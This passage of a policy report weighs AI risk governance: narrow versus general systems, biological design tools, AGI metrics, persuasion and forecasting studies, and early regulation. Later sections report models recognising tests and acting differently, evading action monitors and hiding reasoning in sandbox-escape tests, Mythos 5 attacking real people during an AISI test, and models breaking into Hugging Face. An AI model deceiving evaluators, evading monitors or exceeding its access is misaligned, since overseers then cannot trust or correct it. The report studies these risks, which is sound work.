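| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

These grades are the two researchers' own judgements of systems that are no longer new, but the order is still informative. The car is narrower than either language model, yet it scores highest on autonomy and efficacy because it drives among people and nobody can undo a collision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is as broad as ChatGPT-3.5 but has more effect on the world, partly because its developer connected it to tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider efficacy only a loose proxy for what a system can do in areas that matter, but it comes closer to measuring danger than breadth does.

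### Narrow systems that can do serious harm

The best-known evidence that a narrow AI system can be dangerous is an experiment by a small drug company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals. The organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to speak about how AI for drug discovery might be misused. Its program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and scores them, normally lowering the score for predicted toxicity. The researchers changed it to raise the score instead. In under six hours the program proposed 40,000 molecules, including known chemical weapons and new substances that it predicted would be more toxic than the nerve agent VX. The researchers published a commentary on the work in 2022. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they did not make or test any of the molecules.

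MegaSyn did one kind of task, and people chose its goal. It was hazardous because it was capable in a field where the same ability can be used to find lethal compounds. The experiment also shows a gap in use-based rules that is unrelated to generality. The program was intended for medicine, and drug discovery is not one of the eight areas in Annex III of the EU AI Act. Yet a small change to the scoring was enough to make it design toxic molecules instead.

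It is unclear how much the experiment proves. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what seemed possible in theory had repeatedly failed in practice. She thought that regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology readily helps to make weapons. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, draws the more defensible conclusion that the experiment established how easily someone can redirect such a program, but left open whether the proposed molecules were as toxic as predicted. An attacker with the list would still have to make a substance, produce enough of it and deliver it. The researchers who ran the experiment suggested modest controls, such as checking users' credentials, limiting how many molecules each user can generate and offering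 the software only through an interface that the developer supervises.

Specialised biological models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Scientists use them to design proteins or predict the effects of mutations, but RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* warns that malicious actors could use some of them to engineer more dangerous pathogens. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes these models as a different threat surface from language models, and GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* says that policies written with chatbots in mind may miss them. For example, a rule that applies above a certain amount of training computation assumes that computation indicates danger, which may not be true of biological models.

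Evidence of actual risk was thin in 2024, when *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* reviewed the available studies. It found many of them speculative or weak in method, and concluded that neither the language models nor the biological tools of the time posed an immediate risk. By March 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, had concluded that capabilities were advancing faster than governance and safety measures, according to its *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*. Its next review, that spring, described progress in biological tools as steady and incremental. Neither judgement is evidence that anyone has used such a tool in an attack.

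*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) surveys several safeguards that developers have tried: leaving hazardous material out of the training data, trying to remove hazardous knowledge afterwards, restricting who can use a model, screening requests and results, and trying to make the model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) resistant to harmful retraining. None of these is reliable alone. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, excluded viruses known to infect humans from its training data, but other researchers later trained the model further and recovered a modest ability in that area. Safeguards are also rare. Only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any.

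Developers can also train chatbots to recognise and refuse dangerous requests, though how well this works varies greatly between models. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested such refusals and found the strongest protection in a handful of highly capable models whose developers keep the weights private. A user whose request is refused by those models may find a more permissive model to download. A specialised model that takes in one genetic sequence and returns another has no conversation that could reveal the user's intent, so its developer has to rely more on screening and access control. In this respect, a narrow system can be harder to make safe than a general one.

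Some proposals for AI regulation treat specialisation in certain fields as a reason for more control. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would put a system that specialises in biological design, critical infrastructure, defence or aviation in a stricter tier than a general system of equal ability. The proposal would also move a system up a tier if it works for long periods with delegated authority to act, even when its ability alone would not justify this. Aguirre makes a similar exception to his own scheme. He would probably place an expert virology system in a higher tier even if it were narrow and passive.

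A narrow system can be dangerous because it acts autonomously, even if it has no specialist knowledge. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates self-driving cars, surgical robots and industrial machines as high-risk because they act in places where errors injure people and cannot be reversed. These dangers are familiar. Engineers know roughly how a car can fail, and road and medical regulators already exist. A single crash usually harms only the people nearby, although a fault in shared software could cause the same failure across a fleet.

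### What breadth adds

Breadth still matters, mainly because it changes who can do harm and how well anyone can foresee it. At a Federation of American Scientists (2026) meeting on AI and biology, several participants stressed that general-purpose models can give knowledge and problem-solving help to a wider range of people, including malicious ones. Others were more concerned that specialised tools raise the limit of what sophisticated actors can achieve. Someone who cannot frame a protein-design problem or interpret the output will get little use from a specialised program, but a general model can explain both in plain language and then answer the next question in a different field.

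Breadth also lets skills carry over from one area to another, as they did when training in coding made Mythos Preview a strong hacker. Evaluators therefore have to test a general model in many fields, and may overlook the one that matters. Morris and colleagues worry about the order in which a model gains skills, since it might learn a lot about chemical engineering before it reasons well about ethics. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect highly specialised agents to cause serious problems within their field but not across the economy. They argue that general agents may carry risks from one sector to another or behave unexpectedly in settings nobody planned for.

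The ability to plan adds a further danger, though this danger depends on autonomy as well as breadth. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that combine a general model's reasoning with planning, memory and outside software, and can carry out complex workflows by themselves. They can use specialised biological tools. The tool provides expert ability in one field, while the agent has the breadth to prepare the inputs, interpret the results and decide what to try next. That work used to require a trained scientist, which was itself a barrier to misuse. The Forum, an industry body, considers some of these tools more worrying than others, and sets aside many that only classify or check biological data.

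These combinations are a problem for any rule that divides systems into narrow and general ones. An evaluator who tests the biological tool alone may find that only experts can misuse it, and one who tests the agent alone may find that it is mediocre at biology. Neither would have tested what a user can do with both. Breadth increases the danger from whatever ability and autonomy a system already has, but it isn't dangerous by itself. The ChatGPT of 2023 could attempt almost any written task, but it wasn't good enough at most of them to worry many security specialists.

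### Measuring AGI

If the combination of properties matters, a regulator might hope for a single measure of how close a system is to AGI. The most detailed attempt is by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They count a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They based their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from over a century of human test results and which divides intelligence into broad abilities and many narrower ones. They chose ten broad components, adapted human tests for each and weighted each at 10%. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

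| Component (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
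| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The scores show quick but very uneven progress. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics, reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. The totals also depend on how the ten results are combined. Because Hendrycks and colleagues add them, a model that could never store a long-term memory might still reach 90%. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten results and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero. Adding is better for recording progress, but multiplying would be better for checking whether a system can replace a person who needs all ten abilities. Neither total can be used as a score for the models of late 2026.

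The measure has a more basic limitation for security, because Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test what educated people can commonly do and leave out specialist know-how. The score includes the ability to hear a rhythm but not the ability to break into a corporate network. A developer could therefore make a model much better at hacking without changing its score, or raise the score by improving the model's hearing without making it any more dangerous.

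Other definitions would be no easier to put into law. OpenAI's charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, so the test involves both autonomy and the labour market. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Google DeepMind's grid uses levels instead of one threshold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the company also remains linked to the choice of benchmarks and any later revision, which would be awkward if a regulator relied on the grid.

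Jon Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, thinks the discussion of AGI distracts from real problems. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) complains that definitions of AGI are "all over the map", ranging from human-level intelligence to a new form of life, and that such a loose idea supports contradictory forecasts of order and chaos. He argues that technology companies and defence contractors gain from the excitement, and that established AI firms may welcome safety rules that burden smaller rivals. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero. He is more worried that officials will trust automated systems too much, start wars in the belief that AI will win them quickly, or neglect human skills.

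Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Lindsay uses "AGI" to mean a single system that exceeds humans in every area, while Hendrycks and colleagues require only the abilities of one well-educated adult. His forecast could be right about the first kind of system and wrong about the second. But his objection is strong against any law that would take effect when a developer reaches "AGI", since companies could argue for years over whether they had. It is much weaker against rules based on particular abilities. The testers who ran Mythos Preview through a simulated network attack did not need to define general intelligence, and the Australian government had to deal with a breach whether or not the agent responsible was close to AGI.

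### Building specialised or non-agentic systems instead

Since the worst dangers come from a combination of properties, developers could avoid them by leaving one out. Eric Drexler made an early case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), with a model called Comprehensive AI Services. He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a part or checking a proof. Some would help to develop new ones. Together, the services could eventually do everything people want from a superintelligence, without any single agent that pursues goals of its own.

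Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and pioneer of modern AI, would keep AI's breadth but remove its agency. In a 2025 paper, he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that builds theories to explain what it observes and uses them to answer questions, with an estimate of how uncertain each answer is. It would not have goals in the world or act on its answers, but it could serve as a guardrail on other systems. Before an agent took a step, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the step would cause harm, and software could block the step if that probability was too high. Such a check might have suited the Medicare case, where a harmless task included a harmful step, though using Scientist AI as a guardrail would still leave agents in use.

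Bengio told Canada's parliament, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous if misused and that the harms they might do are the most uncertain. He said a law requiring more oversight of them would encourage developers to build specialised systems, which he believed most users in business, science and medicine wanted anyway. Developers could also make a general model "much more innocuous", he said, by turning it into a specialised one that knew only about certain questions.

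This is plausible for a model that answers questions about insurance claims. It is less convincing for one that specialises in toxic molecules or viruses. Either way, the developer has to make sure that the unwanted knowledge is gone. Evo 2's developers tried to keep certain knowledge out from the start, but further training brought some of it back. An instruction to discuss only insurance restricts what a model will normally do, but leaves its other abilities in place.

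A second difficulty is that people can restore the missing property. A programmer can connect a system that only answers questions to software that repeatedly queries it for the next step and carries out the answer. People can also link narrow services into something that behaves like a general agent, as happens when an agent runs biological tools. Drexler's services may still be easier to inspect than one large model, because each has a known task and people can require approval before one hands work to another. That advantage lasts only as long as users tolerate being interrupted for approval.

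In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a system that acts on its own will tend to beat one that waits for a person, because it works faster and can learn from the results of its actions. Companies have since invested as if this were true. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the software company Salesforce, which aimed to deploy one billion agents by the end of 2025. A business that wants to automate a job needs a system that can handle the job's varied tasks, and it saves little if an employee must approve each one.

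Companies still use specialised systems, such as banks' scoring models, but market incentives are unlikely to keep developers away from general agents. Aguirre accepts this. He advocates what he calls Tool AI, which can be very capable as long as it stays under meaningful human control, and he expects companies to choose it only if governments cap computing power and use liability to make the most dangerous combination expensive. In his testimony, Bengio also relies on the law to change what developers build. Commercial pressure is therefore a strong objection to relying on voluntary change, but a weaker one to legislation. Laws that reward narrowness would still need an exception for fields such as biological design, or they would encourage developers to build the specialised models that worry biosecurity researchers.

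## What would change if AI far exceeded human ability

The dangers described so far come from systems that people can mostly still test, outnumber and switch off. The third step of the argument concerns systems that far exceed human ability. Some parts of ordinary risk management would then stop working, because they are built on the assumption that nothing involved is much more able than a person. Testers assume they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Security planners assume that attackers have human skill and limited numbers. Operators and regulators assume they will have time to react, and nearly everyone who tests a product assumes it does not recognise the test.

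Any one of these four assumptions can fail without the others, even if AI falls short of superintelligence. A system that exceeds people only in speed, for example, can break an assumption that depends on people keeping up. AI in late 2026 is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others, so the assumptions are not equally secure.

### When testers cannot judge the answers

The credit-scoring model was easy to check because past records showed who had defaulted. On harder tasks, an expert often has to read the answer and judge whether it is right. This works while the expert understands the subject about as well as the system does. Once the system understands it better, the expert may approve a plausible mistake or reject a correct answer that looks strange. The consequences would be worst if the answer concerned safety, such as an argument that a new model is harmless.

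The problem sometimes has a solution. In mathematics, people can confirm that a proof is correct even if they could not have found it themselves. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed, was proved with AI in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long computers need to solve certain logic problems. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step of an argument. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people may also learn to improve a proof they could not have found.

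Such checking requires a precise statement of what counts as correct, and someone has to put the argument into a form that software can read. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with code for a proof checker. Human readers have to assess the rest. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on fewer than one in ten.

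A proof checker cannot determine which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices with experts' on 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model's choices matched the experts' 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would score 50%, and with only 92 pairs the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the best model's score was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

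This unevenness matters because developers hope to use AI to check the work of more capable AI. Checking requires the kind of judgement *TASTE* measures, which models do not seem to gain from skill at proofs. The test also relies on expert opinion as its answer key, a limitation that will grow as models improve. A much more capable system might disagree with the experts for good reasons. It would then score lower, and the experts could not easily tell whether its judgement was worse or better than theirs.

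### Attackers without human limits

Security planners estimate how many people have the skill for an attack, how many targets those people can work on at once and what they stand to gain. They rarely try to keep out every possible attacker. A small company can get by with mediocre defences partly because the best hackers are few and have richer targets.

In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked a US Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading company announced that its next model could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers as capable as the top 1% of humans in the field. Jim Mitre directs research on emerging risks at RAND.

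The number of these experts matters as much as their skill. Suppose one expert needs a week to search an organisation's network for a way in. Ten could search about 500 networks in a year, while a million could search a million networks in the first week, including those of small hospitals and town councils that experts had previously ignored. A risk assessment that rated these places as unlikely targets would quickly become wrong, even if their own systems hadn't changed.

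Mitre was most concerned with war between states. A country whose model was good enough at finding and exploiting flaws might disable an enemy's networks before the enemy could respond. He advised the government to experiment with the technology and plan for several contingencies, including a loss of control, but did not propose a particular rule for developers. His example of a million AI programmers does not settle whether attackers or defenders would gain more, since the programmers could also repair software. Running that many copies would take a great deal of computing power, so the number of expert attackers would depend on who had access to the chips and the model. A government can observe that access more easily than it can count talented criminals.

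The need for skill in persuasion has also limited what attackers can do. Fraud and covert influence campaigns require persuasive people, each of whom can hold only so many conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI removes that limit. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

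The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Professional canvassers moved it by 6.9 points, 5.9 points less than the AI. None of the 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects in the first two experiments exceeded the AI average.

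The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had spent eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds. Accuracy mattered little, and participants mostly could not tell when a claim was false.

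So the AI needed only more arguments than a champion debater, not better ones, and an attacker could deliver them to thousands of people at once. The finding also suggests a modest defence for text platforms, which can limit the length and speed of messages more easily than they can check every claim. But the experiments used paid volunteers who had agreed to a long conversation, and people online may not talk to a stranger for that long.

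### When people cannot react in time

Many safety procedures rely on a person to notice a problem and stop the machine, but an AI agent can take many actions while its supervisor is still reading about the first. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think requiring human approval for every action usually fails, because either the supervisor starts approving everything without checking or a competitor with fewer checks wins the business.

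Narayanan and Kapoor prefer safeguards that work as fast as the machine. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new circuit breakers that halt trading. In a nuclear reactor, narrow automatic tools handle whatever needs superhuman speed, while people keep control of the plant as a whole. They would also give each AI system only the access its task requires and make its actions reversible where possible, so that people can undo a mistake they were too slow to prevent.

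A circuit breaker needs a condition that trips it, such as a sudden fall in prices on a stock exchange. For an agent, an engineer cannot always write that condition in advance, because a harmful step may look much like ordinary work, as when the OpenAI agent opened files in the Medicare portal during a research task. Also, while an agent can restore a deleted record from a backup, it cannot undo some harm, such as publishing private data.

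Governments need months or years to notice a danger, agree on a response and put it into effect. That may be fast enough if models improve at a steady pace, but perhaps not if AI speeds up the work of improving them.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Companies already use AI to speed up AI research and development, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes. If better models make research faster, and faster research produces better models, progress could accelerate. That would shorten the time between the first warning sign in a test and a fully dangerous ability.

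A calculation with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose a developer sees a warning sign when the dangerous ability is four equal stages of research away. In the first case, research continues at today's speed and each stage takes three months. In the second, every completed stage doubles the speed of research. In the third, only half the work in each stage speeds up this way, because the other half consists of experiments that AI cannot accelerate.

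| Speed of research | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 12 months |
| Doubles after each stage | 3 months | 1.5 months | 0.75 months | 0.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Doubles, but half the work cannot speed up | 3 months | 2.25 months | 1.9 months | 1.7 months | 8.8 months |

A regulator that needed eight months to respond would act in time in the first and third cases, but more than two months late in the second. More than half of the 5.6 months would pass during the first stage, when progress still looks normal and the regulator would have little reason to hurry.

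The third case is more realistic than the second because researchers have to test their ideas. Models can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but the experiment still needs chips, money and time to run. If half the work cannot speed up, the warning time in this example cannot fall below six months, however capable the AI becomes.

Narayanan and Kapoor see other limits on progress. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and for decades they neglected neural networks, the technology behind today's models. They also cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If AI greatly increases the number of papers, progress may not keep pace. The *TASTE* results fit this view, since a model that cannot pick the better proposal will waste experiments. However, that test covered only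 safety research, and models may judge better in work where a benchmark quickly shows whether an idea succeeded.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, though they do not rule out a self-reinforcing acceleration. They argue that even very fast progress in the laboratory would matter less than it seems, because benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, and companies take decades to reorganise around a new technology. This argument is persuasive about economic change but less reassuring about security, because attackers can use AI without reorganising a company, and a developer can use a model internally well before its release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Some proposals would therefore directly limit the use of AI to improve AI.

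### When the system recognises the test

A test is informative only if the system behaves much the same way outside it. Regulators learned this from Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training data includes a lot of writing about how people test AI.

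Recent models seem to recognise tests more often. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures. During automated safety audits, Anthropic examined its models' internal activity for signs that a model was treating the situation as a test and that this was affecting its behaviour. It found such signs in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit's conclusions for the effect.

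The evidence on the direction of the effect is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave models a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts. When the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

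In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models, acting as agents, responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose worsened them. For instance, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would otherwise respect.

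A regulator therefore cannot correct test results by a standard amount, because a test may make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. But good results deserve less trust than bad ones, because a model that recognises a test may be showing the tester what they want to see. Bad behaviour is harder to dismiss, even when the model writes that nothing around it is real.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of AISI's own tests. The model had tried to attack real people by tampering with software they might use. In replays of the test, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar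 results with other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment whether or not the model believes it is in a simulation.

### Watching models at work

If tests before release become less reliable, safety depends more on watching models while they work. A developer can have a second AI system review an agent's actions, the reasoning text it writes before acting, or both. Researchers call a system monitorable to the extent that such a monitor can catch its undesirable behavior.

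In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI might change. They expected it to erode unless someone intervened. AISI then tracked the properties relevant to this oversight while testing new models before release. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

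Frontier models can solve much harder problems than before without writing out any steps, so a monitor that reads their reasoning may have nothing to read. They have also become better at leaving particular things out of their written reasoning when instructed to. When AISI told models to escape from weakly protected simulated sandboxes, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. They also frequently considered that they might be in a test, and sometimes behaved differently when observed.

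凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, mentions several conditions that limit what these tests prove. The models were instructed to hide or escape, and AISI has no figures on how often they do either in ordinary use. Mythos 5.2 refused most of the escape tasks, and the reported success rate excludes those refusals. The tested version also lacked its usual safeguards. Models still had difficulty keeping something out of their reasoning over very long texts, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

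The trend matters more than the present level because it seems to result from progress in AI. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that learned to predict text better in their initial training could also do more without writing out their reasoning. Later training by trial and error could give them more control over what they wrote. OpenAI treats both as imperfect indicators, but concludes that more intelligent models will probably be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

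This is a problem for the controls described earlier. The live monitors that Anthropic found reliable after its 2026 incidents are among the best reasons to think that developers can manage present systems. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents monitoring as more important because developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will behave as intended. A rule that required monitoring but no later checks that it still worked would slowly lose its value.

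### Whether greater intelligence brings greater power

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the assumption, made so far in this report, that superior ability would make a system dangerous or hard to control. They think "intelligence" is too vague to measure on a single scale, and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have nearly the same brains and bodies as their distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge, tools and technology let them alter the planet's climate. People can add AI to those tools, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI to help them.

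Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with those who fear superintelligence about where to intervene. Both sides accept that AI capabilities may keep growing. For humans to lose control, a capable system would also have to acquire a great deal of power and use it against human interests. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent a system from gaining that power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor put little faith in instilling goals. They would keep systems from gaining power by limiting what each one can reach, auditing it, monitoring it and stopping it automatically when something goes wrong. Their wider policy programme relies on making society more resilient.

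Limited access and slow real-world processes could still constrain an AI that far exceeded human ability. A model that can find flaws in any bank's software cannot move money unless it has a connection to the bank. In the test incidents, a correct configuration would have kept Anthropic's models away from real companies, however capable the models were. Drug trials, factory production and court cases also take time, and no amount of reasoning removes the need to run a drug trial.

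The argument is weaker when skill can produce access. A person with a plan for a factory still needs land and money, but a hacker can use knowledge of a software flaw to take control of a computer. OpenAI's models gained access in much this way when they broke into Hugging Face. A system could also gain access by persuading an employee to grant permissions. Limits on access remain the right response, but a system that is very good at hacking or persuasion makes those limits harder to enforce.

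Organisations may also hand over power to AI voluntarily. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to discourage this, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. The self-driving car industry supports their view: Waymo was cautious and prospered, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit had poor safety records and failed. But car crashes are public, and regulators can revoke a licence. Inside a company, staff can come to supervise a model less because it is more capable, as happened at Anthropic with Mythos Preview. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not address Mitre's fear of a first strike.

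### What happened to two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor made their view easier to test by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans in two areas. The first is forecasting geopolitical events, particularly when the humans work in teams with simple tools, and the second is persuading people to act against their own interests. They argued that skilled people are already close to the best that anyone can do in both areas. They also wrote that control would be much easier if fears of superhuman persuasion proved unfounded.

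The persuasion experiments contradict the reasoning behind the second prediction more than the prediction itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines are faster than people, but consider speed irrelevant to most tasks. In text conversations, AI's whole advantage came from speed. But people risk nothing by giving an opinion in a survey, so a shift in opinion does not show that AI can make them act against their interests.

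In one of the experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by nearly 7 pence and the AI raised it by 21 pence. The relative difference is large, but the sums are small. Narayanan and Kapoor had already discounted an earlier experiment with a £20 bonus, arguing that people often give to charity willingly. Nobody has tested whether AI is better than an expert at persuading an engineer to disable a safeguard or a pensioner to empty a savings account, and such a test could hardly be ethical.

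The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. These results make lasting changes of opinion somewhat less worrying, but they offer little reassurance about fraud, because the victim has to believe the story only until the payment goes through.

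The prediction about forecasting has held up better, but only narrowly. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. For the first time, one system ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets. But the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done since. It describes the results as closer to parity than to a win for AI.

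Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes even that, though the firm has an interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters. It argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will overreact whenever the market does. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the US central bank would stop raising interest rates, while the superforecasters barely changed their estimates and proved right. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, has the opposite interest. In 2025 he thought language models could not compete with the best people on political and social questions, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he considers them close.

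The most direct comparison of people and AI systems comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, where both answered the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot in the 2026 results.

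Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the gap between bots and human forecasters to close and then stay near zero if some events are unpredictable and skilled people are already near the limit of what can be predicted. The gap would also be near zero if bots were still improving and had only just caught up. The bots' gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to separate these explanations, so it will take another year or two of results to show whether human forecasters were near a ceiling or bots will overtake them.

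## Whether to design the rules now or wait

The fourth step of the argument is that governments and developers must design broader rules before far more capable systems exist. "Designing now" can mean planning, enacting a rule that takes effect only when it is needed, or imposing duties today. People who disagree about acting early often have different options in mind, and a good argument for one may not justify another.

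### Planning, dormant rules and duties today

When a government plans, it assigns people to study dangers that might arise, decides who would be in charge in an emergency, and perhaps drafts rules without yet passing them. This requires little more than salaries and senior officials' time, and officials can discard the plan if it addresses the wrong danger. But a plan doesn't bind anyone outside the government, so developers can ignore it.

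A dormant rule is already law but requires little or nothing until a measurable condition, such as a test result, triggers it. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, recommends such "if-then" rules for public bodies. Certain capabilities or patterns of incidents would automatically trigger stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Xavier has not tested the proposal in practice. Such a rule takes more work to write than a plan, because legislators must settle in advance what to measure, who will measure it and what happens next. The trigger can also go out of date, as some thresholds based on training computation already have.

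Legislators can also postpone a rule prepared in advance, and ministers can choose not to use it. The EU's duties for high-risk systems had a start date instead of a trigger, but they were already law when legislators postponed them, only weeks before they were due to apply. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations at short notice, but in the Covid-19 pandemic they relied on public health law and a new act instead.

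Duties that apply today, such as testing models or reporting break-ins, cost companies money from the start. Unlike a plan or a draft, they can protect people from a danger nobody foresees, but they are also harder to undo. Capriglione could replace his Texas bill within three months because no company had to comply with it yet. The EU had to pass a new regulation to amend its rules, and companies that had prepared for August 2026 could not get back what they had spent.

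### When acting early pays

Suppose a government must choose between acting early and waiting until the danger is plain. Let *p* be the chance that a dangerous capability arrives before rules begun at that later point could be ready. Let *L* be the loss it would cause, *e* the share of that loss that early rules would avert, and *C* the extra cost of acting early, including the cost of a bad design. Early action pays when

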